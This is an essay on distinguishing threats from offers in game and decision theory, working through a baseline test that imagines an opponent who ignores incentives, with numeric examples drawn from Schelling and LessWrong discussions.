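# Telling threats from offers by imagining an opponent who ignores incentives

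## Why does it matter whether a demand is a threat or an offer?

Threats and offers are both ways of changing what someone does by attaching consequences to the choice. A man who will smash a shop window unless the owner pays him is making a threat, while a glazier who will mend a broken window if the owner pays him is making an offer. In both cases, the owner can pay and have an intact window or keep his money and have a broken one. Most people would still tell him to refuse the first man and hire the glazier. This advice is practical because threatening someone who never gives in is a waste of effort, so a shopkeeper known for refusing threats should receive fewer of them. A shopkeeper known for turning glaziers away gets no similar benefit and is left with broken windows.

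To follow the advice, the owner has to know whether he faces a threat or an offer, and the difference is hard to define. The question belongs to game theory, which studies choices whose results also depend on what other people choose, and to decision theory, which studies what makes a choice good. One proposed test is to consider what the other party would do if it believed that no incentive could move the person it was dealing with. Explaining why such an indirect test might be useful requires a small example and a few terms.

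### A demand and a sale

Blair may demand 4 from Victor. If Victor pays, Blair gains 4 and Victor loses 4. If Victor refuses, Blair may harm him, in which case Victor loses 10 and Blair loses 1, since doing harm takes trouble and carries risk. If Blair never makes the demand, both get 0. These numbers are payoffs, which measure how much each outcome is worth to each person, counting everything that person cares about.

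| What happens | Blair | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Blair makes no demand | 0 | 0 |
| Blair demands, Victor pays | 4 | −4 |
| Blair demands, Victor refuses, Blair walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Blair demands, Victor refuses, Blair does the harm | −1 | −10 |

A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation a player might meet in the game. For example, Blair's strategy might be "demand 4, and do the harm if Victor refuses", and Victor's might be "pay if she asks". Decision theorists often call a strategy a policy.

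As things stand, Blair's demand should fail. The usual way to see this is backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as finding the best move at the end of the game, taking it as given, and working back towards the start. Blair moves last. Once Victor has refused, harming him gets her −1 and walking away gets her 0, so she walks away. Victor can foresee this, so he compares 0 for refusing with −4 for paying, and refuses. Blair can foresee his refusal, so if asking takes any effort, she doesn't ask.

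She lacks credibility because Victor has no reason to expect her to do what she says. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, used a game with the same structure, where the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He saw a "built-in implausibility" in threats generally, because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off.

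The remedy is commitment, which means arranging in advance to take a later action even if it will then be against one's interest. Suppose Blair leaves a deposit of 3 with a friend, who will keep it if Blair ever lets a refusal pass. After a refusal, she would lose 3 by walking away and only 1 by doing the harm, so she does the harm. If Victor knows about the deposit, he compares −4 with −10 and pays. Blair collects 4, gets her deposit back and never has to harm anyone. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) also treats commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to her own alternatives in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Any deposit above 1 would work here. With a smaller one, Blair would still walk away after a refusal, and she would lose the deposit. Victor must also know about the commitment, because otherwise he will refuse and both of them will suffer for it.

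The threat can also work if Victor isn't certain of the harm. If he puts its probability at *p*, refusing costs him 10*p* on average and paying costs him 4, so he pays whenever *p* is above 0.4. Schelling shows that a threatener who fears the threat may fail for an unrelated reason (a lost letter, a misjudged victim) does best to threaten the smallest risk that still works. Suppose Victor will refuse no matter what with probability *q*. Committing to certain harm then earns Blair 4(1 − *q*) − *q* on average, which is positive only if *q* is below 0.8. Committing to a risk of harm just over 0.4 earns her about 4(1 − *q*) − 0.4*q*, which stays positive until *q* reaches about 0.91.

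Blair's threat can work even if the harm would hurt her more than it hurts Victor. Schelling argues against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who took roughly the view that a threat works because the harm would hurt the target more than the threatener. Suppose Blair would lose 50 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat. If her deposit is larger than 50 and Victor knows it, he still compares −4 with −10, and he still pays. Her own loss matters only to the extent that the threat might fail.

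A seller has an item that costs her 2 to supply and is worth 6 to Victor, and she asks 4 for it. Each gains 2 if Victor buys, and both get 0 if he doesn't. By the ordinary standard this is an offer, a conditional proposal that leaves the target no worse off than if the proposer had not dealt with him.

Offers can involve commitment too, so the presence of a commitment doesn't make a proposal a threat. A seller who takes Victor's 4 and keeps the item gains 4 instead of 2, so Victor needs a way to hold her to the deal before he pays. Schelling points out that this is why a company benefits from others' right to sue it. Without that right, the company couldn't make promises that others could rely on. The seller might also bind herself to a final price of 5.50, leaving Victor a gain of only 0.50. Schelling's analysis of bargaining implies that whoever first makes a binding final offer can take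 most of the gain. Victor may resent the price, but he is still better off than if he had never met her.

If Blair's harm in the demand is 6 instead of 10, Victor gets −4 if he pays and −6 if he refuses, so paying is better by 2. Paying is also better by 2 in the sale, where he gets 2 if he pays and 0 if he refuses. The negative numbers don't distinguish the demand from the sale, because payoffs of this kind have no natural zero. Schelling rescales them freely on the ground that only the differences between a player's payoffs matter. Subtracting 6 from all of Victor's payoffs in the sale changes his two options to −4 and −6, the same as in the demand. If Victor compares only these two options, he will pay in both cases.

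The two cases still differ in a third number, the payoff he would have had if the other party had stayed away. In the demand this payoff is 0, which is better than either of his options. In the rescaled sale it is −6, the same as if he refuses. This point of comparison is called a baseline, or default.

The third number matters because Victor's policy can affect which situations he ends up in. Suppose Blair and the seller can both foresee what he will do. If he accepts whatever beats refusing, he loses 4 to Blair and gains 2 from the seller. If he refuses everyone, Blair sees that a demand backed by a commitment would get her −1, so she leaves him alone. He then gets 0 with Blair, but also 0 with the seller. He does best by refusing Blair and buying from the seller, which gives him 0 and 2. He can follow that policy only if he can tell the threat from the offer, and it helps him only if Blair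 foresees his refusal and adjusts to it.

### Threats, promises and warnings

Schelling's definitions sort these cases by the speaker's incentives. In a threat, the speaker says she will respond to some event in a way she would clearly prefer not to once it has happened. A threat therefore fixes a reaction, rather than an action as an ordinary commitment does. In a warning, the speaker reports what she will do in her own interest anyway. Telling a trespasser that she will call the police is a warning on this account, because she would have good reason to call them. Telling him that she will shoot is a threat. Warnings can benefit both sides, since they may prevent an outcome that neither wants.

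Schelling notes that the line between the two is less firm than it looks. Suppose Blair leaves her deposit on Monday, which changes her incentives, and speaks to Victor on Tuesday. Her message is then in effect a warning, because she is telling him the truth about what she will have reason to do, and someone who judged only that message would excuse her.

A promise commits the speaker to something the other party wants, and every working threat includes a promise not to punish a target who complies. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson, 2018) points out that punishment can't influence people who expect it whatever they do. If Blair were going to harm Victor even after he paid, Victor would get −14 by paying and −10 by refusing, so he would refuse. Here Blair has an incentive to keep the implied promise, because harming Victor after he paid would lower Blair's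 payoff by 1 and gain Blair nothing. By contrast, a kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may want to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

Schelling also observes that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. The seller must give up an item worth 2 to her every time Victor accepts. Blair gives up nothing when Victor pays, so as long as he believes her, she loses no more by threatening a harm of 100 than a harm of 10. This difference helps explain why threats tend to be larger than they need to be, but it doesn't amount to a definition, and Schelling doesn't present it as one.

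Schelling has trouble saying what a promise is. It could be defined as a commitment that the other party welcomes, but whether she welcomes it can depend on the baseline. In one of his games, a player combines a threat with a promise, and the promise assures the second player of 4 where she would otherwise have got 0 for complying. But the threat would not have worked without the promise, and with no working threat she would have had 5. The promise therefore leaves her 4 better off if the threat is taken as given, and 1 worse off if it is not. Schelling then tries defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release, but this also fails when an irrevocable act takes the place of a pledge. He ends by treating "threat" and "promise" as names for two aspects of one tactic, which can be told apart by the second party's interest only in simple cases.

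*Is that a threat?* (Schiller, 2021) draws on the philosophy of language to argue that a speaker who threatens someone is trying to get them to accept that they are now in a different game, a subgame in which they are "under threat" because the action they like best will probably bring retaliation. Schiller illustrates this with a textbook game in which two monkeys want some fruit. Big Monkey chooses whether to wait or climb, and then Little Monkey makes the same choice. If Big Monkey waits, Little Monkey's best reply is to climb, which gives Big Monkey 9 and Little Monkey 1. But if Little Monkey can convince Big Monkey that it will wait no matter what, Big Monkey can no longer expect that outcome. Waiting would now leave both with 0, so Big Monkey climbs, and they get 4 each. Blair's deposit changes Victor's game in the same way, by lowering his payoff for refusing from 0 to −10.

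Schiller also uses this to distinguish warnings from threats. To warn someone is to inform him about the game he is already in, while to threaten him is to change the game. If you step onto a rope bridge and I call out that it will break, I have warned you. If a bystander tells Victor that Blair will hurt him unless he pays, that is also a warning. The same sentence from Blair would be a threat, because only Blair controls what follows. Schiller admits that it is hard to classify a case where I already expect to push you off the bridge if you cross, and I tell you so. He doesn't settle whether I am informing you or threatening you, and the case is close to that of Blair on Tuesday.

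The account separates threats from warnings well. It helps less with offers, because they also change the game. Before the seller spoke, Victor had no way of getting the item. To say that Blair's change is a threat and the seller's isn't, one has to add that only Blair made Victor's situation worse than it was in the game they were playing before, so the distinction depends on a baseline again.

### Nesov's question

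Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) centres on this difficulty. It was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the recent discussion has taken place. The forum mostly uses "blackmail" to mean extortion in general, so Blair counts as a blackmailer although she has no secret to reveal. The post begins with a definition much like the one above. In blackmail, another agent's decision leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. The default is what would have happened if the blackmailer had decided not to blackmail. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for you than the options you are offered.

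He then asks why the default should matter. By the time Victor decides, Blair has already made her demand, so Victor can no longer bring about the outcome in which she never made it, and he knows that it did not happen. If outcomes that did not happen can matter, Victor needs a reason to care about that one in particular. If they can't, holding back from harm looks the same as doing good, and Blair could describe her side of the deal as, in Nesov's phrase, a "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

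Nesov hypothesizes that "blackmail" is what it feels like from the inside when the mind advises against cooperating, through some process that people don't understand, rather than a simple property of the decision problem. If he is right, "don't give in to blackmail" gives almost no guidance, because the hard part is telling blackmail from trade, and the rule only repeats what intuition has already decided. He suggests that a formal account might be possible, perhaps one in which the default is the case where the other agent spends less of its resources on influencing you, but says he doesn't see it clearly.

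He is right that Victor's two remaining options can't settle the question, as the rescaled sale shows. But the game also includes Blair's decision whether to make the demand, which may depend on what she expects Victor to do. One commenter under the post argued that Blair would have left Victor alone if he had convincingly bound himself never to pay, whereas no commitment of his would have made a benevolent monster turn up with $1,000. Nesov replied by asking what formal feature of the situation justifies distinguishing the two cases.

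That reply seems too demanding as a defence of Nesov's hypothesis, because a description of a decision problem can include a link between Victor's policy and Blair's choice. It does expose a gap, though, because real situations don't specify a default. "Blair makes no demand" is an obvious default in the example only because the example lists it, with a payoff of 0 for everyone. In a real situation, the default might be what usually happens between such people, what the other party morally owes, or what it would do if it thought it couldn't change the target's behaviour, and these can disagree. Nesov's hypothesis loses its force if we can use one of these defaults to tell threats from offers without first knowing whether Victor ought to pay.

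## How does imagining a target that ignores incentives identify a threat?

MBlume, a commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, suggested a default of this sort, which is what the other player would do if they did not see you as "an agent capable of responding to incentives". MBlume gave the idea only a few lines and admitted it wasn't quite rigorous, so it helps to spell it out as a procedure.

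An unresponsive agent is one whose choice would stay the same whatever consequences other people attached to it. Victor isn't like that. He pays Blair when refusing would cost him 10 and keeps his money when refusing would cost him nothing, which makes him responsive. The unresponsive-target test supposes that Blair is wrong about him:

1. Suppose Blair believes, from the start, that Victor will make the same choice whatever she says or does.
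2. Find the strategy that is best for Blair if she believes this.
3. Work out what Victor would get if she followed that strategy. This is the baseline.
4. Compare Victor's actual options with the baseline. If they are all worse, he faces a threat. If at least one is better and none is worse, he has an offer.

Let *c* be the constant choice that Blair expects from Victor, and let *B*(*s*, *c*) and *V*(*s*, *c*) be what Blair and Victor get when she follows strategy *s* and he chooses *c*. Her best strategy, *s*\*, maximizes *B*(*s*, *c*), and the baseline is *V*(*s*\*, *c*). In the examples here, *c* is "Victor keeps his money", but it isn't always so obvious what an unresponsive agent would do.

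In the original demand, Blair now expects Victor to keep his money no matter what. She would get −1 from making the demand and doing the harm, and 0 from leaving him alone, so she leaves him alone. Victor's baseline is therefore 0. His actual options, −4 and −10, are both worse than that, so the demand is a threat.

Blair must believe from the start that Victor will never pay, because this belief affects what she does before she speaks. If she holds it, she has no reason to leave a deposit with a friend to back up her threat. Suppose she learns that he will never pay only after leaving 3 with the friend, who will return it only if Victor pays or suffers. Harming him now loses her 1 but gets back her 3, so she does it. The baseline would then be −10, and paying 4 would seem to leave Victor better off. MBlume makes a similar argument, in passing, about players who make themselves sadistic so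 that their threats look like offers.

In the sale, a seller who believes that Victor will never pay could still give him the item, but that would lower her own payoff by 2. She therefore keeps it, and Victor's baseline is 0. Victor actually gets 2 if he buys and 0 if he doesn't, so the seller is making an offer. Rescaling his payoffs changes the baseline and the options in the same way, so it is still an offer.

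Some proposals don't fit either description. If the seller says "buy this for 4 or I will hurt you", Victor gets 2 by buying, which is better than the baseline of 0, and −10 by refusing, which is worse. She has added a threat to an offer that he would have accepted anyway. The threat starts to matter once she asks for more than 6. At a price of 7, buying gets him −1, so both options are worse than the baseline.

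### The drowning child

MBlume tried the idea on a case from another commenter, Larks, in which someone will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you pay $1,000. This seemed like blackmail to Larks, even though doing nothing is normally the default between strangers.

Victor is beside the pond with a stranger who can swim. In thousands of dollars, saving the child is worth 100 to Victor, and going into the water would cost the stranger 0.1 in ruined clothes. In the first case, she cares about the child, and seeing him safe is worth 5 to her. If she believed that Victor would never pay, she would go in anyway and be 4.9 better off, so Victor's baseline is 100. His actual options are both worse than that, 99 if he pays and 0 if the child drowns, so she is making a threat.

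Now suppose that she doesn't care about the child. If she believed that Victor would never pay, she would stay out of the water, so the baseline is 0. Victor's options are still 99 and 0, but now she is making an offer. MBlume reaches the same two verdicts with an example in which Larks would have helped and Clippy, the forum's stock character who cares only about paperclips, wouldn't.

The callous stranger makes the offer and the kind one makes the threat, although most people would think worse of the callous one. The test doesn't measure blame, but it works well here as a guide to what Victor should do. If he refuses the kind stranger, she will probably go in anyway because she wants the child to live, though she might not if she has committed herself to standing by. If he refuses the callous one, the child dies. But both strangers say the same thing and ask the same price, so the verdict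 depends on what the stranger cares about. Victor may not be able to see that, and a kind stranger who wants the money has good reason to seem callous.

Similar problems come up in everyday transactions. A commenter on Paul Christiano's post *implicit extortion* doubted that threats and offers can be clearly distinguished, since people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they hadn't. The commenter gave three demands to classify: $5 or you don't get this hamburger, $60 or I lock you out of your storage unit, and a daily tip or your latte might be made with a little less care.

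The hamburger is an offer, because a restaurant that expected no money from you wouldn't feed you. Whether the storage company is making a threat depends on why it locks the unit. If it would lock out a customer who was never going to pay, so that it could rent the unit to someone else, then being locked out is the baseline and the $60 is a price. If the only purpose of the lock is to make him pay, the company is making a threat. The barista's case, like that of the stranger at the pond, depends on what she would have done with no hope of a tip. If she would have made the coffee carefully anyway, withholding that care is a threat. If she wouldn't have, she is making an offer.

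Rain isn't a threat to wet anyone without an umbrella, although the same commenter suggested it could be, because it doesn't fall in order to make people carry umbrellas. It would fall just the same on someone who never carried one, so getting wet is already that person's baseline. A reply in the thread made a similar point, that people make threats because they expect you to change your behaviour.

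### Threats that nobody announces

The test applies even when nobody says anything threatening. Christiano's post describes a manipulator who does damage whenever the target doesn't do what the manipulator wants, until the target learns to do it. He is mainly concerned with software that learns by trial and error, though he thinks people and organisations are vulnerable too.

In one of his examples, the manipulator asks for $100 on ten occasions. Each refusal brings an attack that costs the target $150 and the manipulator $500. A target that has learned to pay, but still experiments one time in ten, pays nine times and refuses once. The manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 on the attack, for a profit of $400. If the manipulator believed that the target would never learn, it would not attack, because each attack would waste $500. The target's baseline is therefore $0, but on each occasion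 it must either pay and lose $100 or refuse and lose $150. Both options are worse than the baseline, so this is a threat, even though the manipulator has never mentioned an attack.

Christiano also explains how the manipulator can start with rewards and move on to punishments. At first, the manipulator might send back $20 whenever the target sends $10. The target gains $10 by sending the money and nothing by keeping it, so this is an offer. Once the habit is established, the manipulator reduces the reward and introduces the attacks. Suppose the rewards eventually stop and each failure to pay costs the target $20. The target now loses $10 by sending the money and $20 by keeping it. Sending it is still $10 better than keeping it, so a learner that compares only those two options can't detect the change. But the baseline is 0 throughout, and both options are now worse than that, so the offer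 has become a threat.

### Whose responsiveness changes?

The test changes only what Blair believes about Victor. She still plans ahead and wants the money, and Victor's preferences and options stay the same. Imagining a slightly different change can easily give the wrong answer.

The baseline has to suppose that Blair believes Victor is unresponsive, because his stubbornness keeps her away only if she expects it. If he were unresponsive but she didn't know it, she would still leave her deposit and make her demand. He would refuse, she would harm him, and he would get −10. Compared with that baseline, paying 4 would leave him 6 better off, so the demand would count as an offer.

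We could also keep Blair's view of Victor the same and imagine that she ignores her influence on other people. She then does whatever gives her the highest direct payoff, without considering how anyone will react. We'll call this the direct-payoff version. Harming Victor lowers her payoff by 1, so she doesn't do it, and the baseline is 0. The seller keeps her item, the kind stranger saves the child and the callous one doesn't. These baselines are the same as before because Victor is the only person anyone is trying to influence in these examples, so it makes no difference whether Blair thinks she can't influence him or doesn't consider influence at all.

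The unresponsive-target test and the direct-payoff version can give different results when someone else is watching. Suppose Blair runs a protection racket on a street with two shops, Victor's and a neighbour's. Burning Victor's shop costs her 1 and costs him 10. The neighbour will pay her 4 if he sees Victor pay or Victor's shop burn, but not otherwise. If Blair believes that Victor will never pay, burning his shop still earns her a net 3, so she burns it. The baseline under the unresponsive-target test is therefore −10. Victor gets −4 by paying and −10 by refusing, so her demand counts as an offer. In the direct-payoff version, Blair counts only the cost of 1 and leaves the shop alone, so the baseline is 0 and the demand is a threat.

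Almost anyone would call this a threat, which favours the direct-payoff version as an account of what the word means. The other verdict is better as advice to Victor, because a reputation for refusing won't save his shop when Blair wants to burn it as a warning to his neighbour. The two shopkeepers could protect themselves together, since a fire would earn Blair nothing if she believed that neither of them would ever pay. Extending the supposed belief to everyone on the street therefore makes this count as a threat again, but the resulting advice to refuse, though good for the street, could ruin a shopkeeper who follows it alone.

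In legal scholarship, Elhauge (2016) proposes a similar test in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* to explain why the law condemns some threats to do something lawful but not others. He argues that such a threat is unlawfully coercive only when it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if no threat had been possible. Someone who demands money to keep an embarrassing photograph private makes a contrived threat if she would otherwise have kept it private, but gives an uncontrived warning if she would otherwise have published it. Elhauge's test removes the opportunity to threaten, whereas MBlume's removes the belief that threatening would work. Both remove the reason for doing harm that is useful only as leverage.

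### What do you want other people to expect?

We can also distinguish threats from offers by what Victor would like others to expect of him. A reply under *implicit extortion* says that you are worse off if people expect you to pay extorters and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners, and suggests that this could be the definition. The table below applies it to the examples, assuming that Victor does what the other party expects.

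| Case | Victor's payoff if the other party expects him to refuse | Victor's payoff if the other party expects him to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Blair's original demand | 0 | −4 |
| The sale at a price of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The kind stranger | 100 | 99 |
| The callous stranger | 0 | 99 |
| The protection racket | −10 | −4 |

The middle column is the same as the baseline in the unresponsive-target test, because a Victor who always refuses is one kind of unresponsive target. The reputation version therefore gives the same verdicts in all five cases, including the uncomfortable one about the racket. Its advantage is that we only have to imagine an agent who refuses, rather than one who ignores incentives in general.

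The result depends on what we imagine Victor refusing. Suppose the seller asks 5.50, which leaves him a gain of 0.50. If we imagine him refusing to buy from her at all, this price is an offer. But suppose she would have asked only 4 if she had expected him to refuse anything higher. He would then have gained 2, so he would rather she expected him to refuse 5.50, and by the reputation version she is extorting him. Under the unresponsive-target test, the price is still an offer, because a seller who expects no money from Victor at any price gives him nothing. The reply under Christiano's post seems to count such results in the definition's favor, noting that it can show when something people call trade is morally extortion. That may be right about hard bargaining, but it makes "extortion" cover many deals that leave both sides better off.

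The reputation version also helps explain Christiano's claim that paying a committed extortionist usually has the best consequences, but that a policy of paying is a bad mistake. The policy affects whether the extortionist makes the demand, but once the demand has been made, it is too late for the target's decision about paying to prevent it.

A payment can also affect what other people do later. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that the strongest effect of giving in is to encourage others to extort you too, whereas successful bargaining makes others more likely to trade with you. It adds that these effects could in principle be included in the payoffs. For example, if paying Blair leads two more people to make the same demand, and Victor pays them too, he loses 12 in total, compared with 10 if he refuses. He should therefore refuse even after Blair has made her demand, and he doesn't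 need a special rule about threats to reach this conclusion.

Kingreaper, a commenter under Nesov's post who had argued that Blair would leave a committed refuser alone, said that you want a threatener to pick someone else but a trader to pick you. Another commenter asked whether you could also commit to accepting good trades. Kingreaper agreed but saw no need, since you gain by accepting them anyway. Refusing threats helps you by sending threateners to other victims, but committing to accept only extremely favourable terms would not help you, because it would send traders to other customers.

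SilasBarta thought that the real distinction between blackmail and trade was how the other party will spend its resources, rather than any baseline in the initial proposal. If you give in to blackmailers, they will put more effort into digging up dirt or kidnapping people you love, whereas traders you buy from will put more effort into getting things you want. SilasBarta compared blackmail to an addiction. You would most like not to be addicted, but once you are, you would rather take the drug than go without, and taking it keeps you addicted. A mind that felt compelled to go without would escape. If being addicted were the better state, that compulsion would do you no good, and the situation would feel like trade.

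This doesn't seem to get rid of the baseline. The analogy depends on ranking three outcomes, one of which is not being in the situation at all. For Victor, that outcome is Blair making no demand. He ranks it first, and if he ranked it last, the case would resemble the sale. SilasBarta adds a reason to care about that outcome even after it has become unavailable, which is that a mind disposed to refuse will find itself in fewer situations of this kind.

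### Does the test make refusing right by definition?

Another commenter in the same thread suggested nearly the same default, what the blackmailer would do if it knew that you wouldn't respond, but had two doubts about it. One was that the blackmailer might then do something even worse to you, in which case its demand would count as bargaining. Suppose that Blair would break into Victor's shop if she couldn't get money by asking. She would gain 3 and he would lose 7, but she would rather have 4 without the trouble. Victor's baseline is −7, so when she asks for 4 she is making an offer. In Schelling's terms, she is giving a warning and naming a price for changing her plans. Victor does well to pay, since a reputation for refusing would only have led to the break-in. The test counts her demand as an offer even though he would be better off if she had never existed.

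The procedure uses Blair's payoffs and a supposed belief, so we can apply it without knowing whether Victor ought to pay. This answers the other doubt, that the definition makes "don't respond to blackmail" more or less a tautology. If it did, the rule would be open to Nesov's complaint that it only repeats a judgement we have already made.

It also doesn't follow that Victor should refuse everything the test identifies as a threat. Suppose Blair can't tell who will refuse, and commits to harming everyone who does. As in the earlier calculation, she profits on average as long as fewer than 80% of her targets refuse. If half of them do, she will make the demand of everyone, including Victor. It is still a threat, because she would have left him alone if she had believed he would never pay. But she doesn't believe that, and if he refuses he gets −10.

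## What would an agent that ignores incentives do?

Will Sawin, another commenter under Nesov's post, objected to MBlume that an agent incapable of responding to incentives "is not a well-defined agent". He asked what it would respond to instead, such as a random number generator, subliminal messages or pie. Nesov also asked MBlume which option would count as "not responding" at the pond, since you might be someone who gives away $1,000 by default.

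Blair has to expect an unresponsive Victor to make some constant choice *c*, but the definition doesn't specify which one. The examples so far avoided this problem by assuming that he keeps his money, but a man who gives 4 to anyone who asks is just as unresponsive as one who never gives anything.

### Six versions of Victor

The table below applies the test to Blair's original demand and to the sale at a price of 4, using six possible versions of an unresponsive Victor. It assumes that Blair can ask only once and only for 4, that asking costs her nothing, and that a seller who takes the money must hand over the item.

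| What the other party believes about Victor | Baseline in the demand (real options −4 and −10) | Verdict | Baseline in the sale (real options 2 and 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He never pays | 0 | Threat | 0 | Offer |
| He pays whenever someone asks | −4 | Neither | 2 | Neither |
| He pays at random, half the time | −2 | Threat | 1 | Neither |
| He is absent | 0 | Threat | 0 | Offer |
| He can't receive messages | 0 | Threat | 0 | Offer |
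| He doesn't care about the threatened harm | 0 | Threat | 2 | Neither |

If Blair believes that Victor pays whenever someone asks, she doesn't need a deposit or a threat. She just asks, and he loses 4. Paying her real demand is then no worse for him than this baseline, so the demand is no longer a threat. It isn't an offer either, because he still loses 10 if he refuses.

If she believes that he pays half the time, she asks and gets 2 on average. She doesn't harm him when he refuses, since that would lower her payoff by 1 and change nothing. If he pays with probability *r*, the baseline is −4*r*, which is better than −4 for every *r* below 1, so the demand remains a threat in all those cases. The sale is different. With a probability of one half, its baseline is 1, which is worse than buying and better than not buying, so it no longer counts as an offer.

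A Victor who doesn't care about the harm Blair threatens would refuse her, and she would leave him alone. But the seller isn't threatening any harm, so this Victor buys from him as usual. The baseline for the sale is therefore the same as what actually happens, so the test can't show that Victor gains from it.

The versions that agree in the table can give different baselines when the story changes. Suppose Blair would never break into the shop while Victor is behind the counter, but would clear it out if she found it unattended, which would cost him 7. His baseline is still 0 if he is present and never pays, but it is −7 if he is absent, which makes paying 4 look like an improvement.

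Being unable to read messages doesn't protect Victor from Christiano's manipulator, who never mentions an attack. Victor can still learn from damage, so the manipulator still has a reason to do damage. If Victor doesn't care about his shop, Blair can threaten his van. Victor then pays to save the van, and the baseline falls to −4. Only the versions that fix Victor's actions leave Blair with no way to influence him.

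### What could justify choosing one?

Keeping one's money seems like the natural default because it looks like doing nothing. Nesov also questioned this in a reply to MBlume, asking how to measure effort. If Victor's bank sends Blair 4 every month unless he cancels the payment, doing nothing means paying, and the baseline is −4. It would be strange if Victor's bank instructions determined whether Blair was threatening him.

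In the pond example, this can change whether the stranger is making a threat. If the kind stranger believes that Victor will give her $1,000 whatever she does, she takes the money and saves the child anyway. That leaves him with 99, the same as he really gets by paying, so she is no longer making a threat. The callous stranger would take the money and not save the child, leaving him with −1.

We could instead treat all of Victor's options as equally likely, on the ground that "unresponsive" doesn't favour any of them. But then the baseline depends on how we count the options. If he can pay or refuse, he pays half the time and the baseline is −2. If he can pay in cash, pay by cheque or refuse, he pays two-thirds of the time and the baseline is about −2.67.

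Past behaviour is an even worse guide. If Victor has paid Blair every Friday for ten years, the best prediction is that he will pay this Friday. The baseline would then be −4, and her racket would no longer count as a threat because he had always paid.

A better reason for choosing "never pays" is that Victor wants to use the test to learn whether he would gain from a reputation for refusing. But this turns the test into the reputation version and makes it less general.

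We can make the choice less arbitrary by trying every constant action. Say that Victor faces a threat if there is some constant action that, if Blair believed he would take it, would leave him better off than all his real options. In the demand, never paying gives him 0 and always paying gives him −4. The 0 beats both of his real options, −4 and −10, so he faces a threat. In the sale, never buying gives him 0 and always buying gives him 2, which he can already get by buying, so he doesn't face a threat. The rule still separates the two strangers at the pond. We don't have to decide in advance that refusing is neutral, because the rule selects it when it would help.

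An agent that ignores incentives takes the same action whatever anyone tells him. Someone who always disobeys doesn't qualify, because his action still depends on what he is told. Suppose Blair wants Victor's shop closed on Sundays. If Victor always disobeys, she can get it closed by ordering him to open it. An unresponsive Victor would open every Sunday, or close every Sunday, whatever she said.

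Sometimes neither side has an option that looks like refusing a demand. Larks mentioned that when firefighters strike, the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering people. Sawin compared this to the game of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way. Suppose each side gets 2 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. When the union holds out, the city can get only 1 or 0. But if the union believed the city would never give way, it would give way itself, and the city would get 3. The union is therefore threatening the city, and by the same reasoning the city is threatening the union. Sawin, who took both sides giving way as the default, also concluded that both were being blackmailed, and he called it essentially a coordination problem. But if the unresponsive city always gives way, its baseline is 1 and the union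 is no longer threatening it.

### A demand that has already happened

Even if we settle on a Victor who never pays, the test still depends on what Blair would have done if she had believed this. In fact she believed something else and made her demand, so Nesov's complaint about defaults applies here too. In an exchange with Kingreaper, Nesov argued that if we may compare Victor's options with something impossible, we might as well compare them with the Flying Spaghetti Monster, an internet joke deity, giving Victor $1,000.

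Kingreaper replied that a commitment by Victor could have kept Blair away but couldn't have made the monster appear. Nesov still wanted a formal feature that separates the two cases, since neither happened.

Nesov put the problem more sharply to another commenter, ShardPhoenix, who had suggested that the default is what happens if the other person never communicates with you. Nesov replied that Blair did communicate, through a more or less deterministic decision process. If her demand follows from the facts about her and her situation, then the claim that she made no demand contradicts those facts. Nesov asked why it doesn't then follow that the Moon is made of cheese, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

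ShardPhoenix then suggested comparing what you expect just after the message with what you expected just before it. By this standard, a threat is a bad surprise and an offer is a good one. This avoids imaginary worlds, because Victor really has both expectations. However, if he knows on Thursday that Blair will come on Friday, her arrival doesn't surprise him, so it doesn't count as a threat.

Kingreaper suggested changing as little as possible. We imagine the universe as it was before Blair spoke, alter her brain just enough that she decides not to speak, and let events continue. Unrelated facts stay the same, so the Moon is still made of rock. Nesov asked in reply why someone who cares about the actual world should care about one that is merely similar.

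They were arguing about two separate problems. One is whether Victor can reason about a world without the demand and not contradict himself. The other is why he should care about it.

Nesov thought the key to the first was the difference between what is logically impossible and what the agent can prove impossible. Suppose Blair follows a written procedure so long that Victor can't work through it. If the procedure tells her to make the demand, then it is logically impossible for it to tell her to stay away, just as it is impossible for 17 × 23 to equal 400. But someone who hasn't done the multiplication can suppose the answer is 400 and reason from there, and he will reach a contradiction only if he works out that the answer is 391. Similarly, Victor can consider both things Blair might do as long as he can't prove which she will do.

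That helps Victor before he hears from her, but afterwards he knows what she did. Nesov's version of the problem explicitly assumed that the agent had seen the demand. At that point, it helps to notice that Blair's procedure takes her belief about Victor as an input. If she believes he pays when threatened, the procedure's output is to make the demand. To apply the test, Victor works out what the output would be if she believed he never pays. This is a different calculation, so its answer can't contradict the first one, just as 17 × 22 = 374 doesn't contradict 17 × 23 = 391.

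A commenter in a later forum discussion made the related point that the useful question is what would have happened if we had behaved differently, or if others had believed that we would, rather than if the extortionist had decided not to extort. That question also explains the difference between Blair and the monster, since Victor's reputation affects Blair's decision but not whether the monster exists.

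Why he should care is harder to answer. Blair's answer to a different input can't change what he gets from her today, so it matters only for his choice of policy. Nesov later guessed that in blackmail you are willing to accept a loss in the actual world to make that world less likely and better ones more likely. Stuart Armstrong objected that this also describes the blackmailer. Someone who commits to setting off nuclear weapons if you refuse him accepts a terrible result in one world so that it will probably never happen. Nesov tried to distinguish the two by what each party could still change, but Armstrong said he needed examples to follow the argument, and the exchange ended without agreement.

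### Setting Victor's choice by hand

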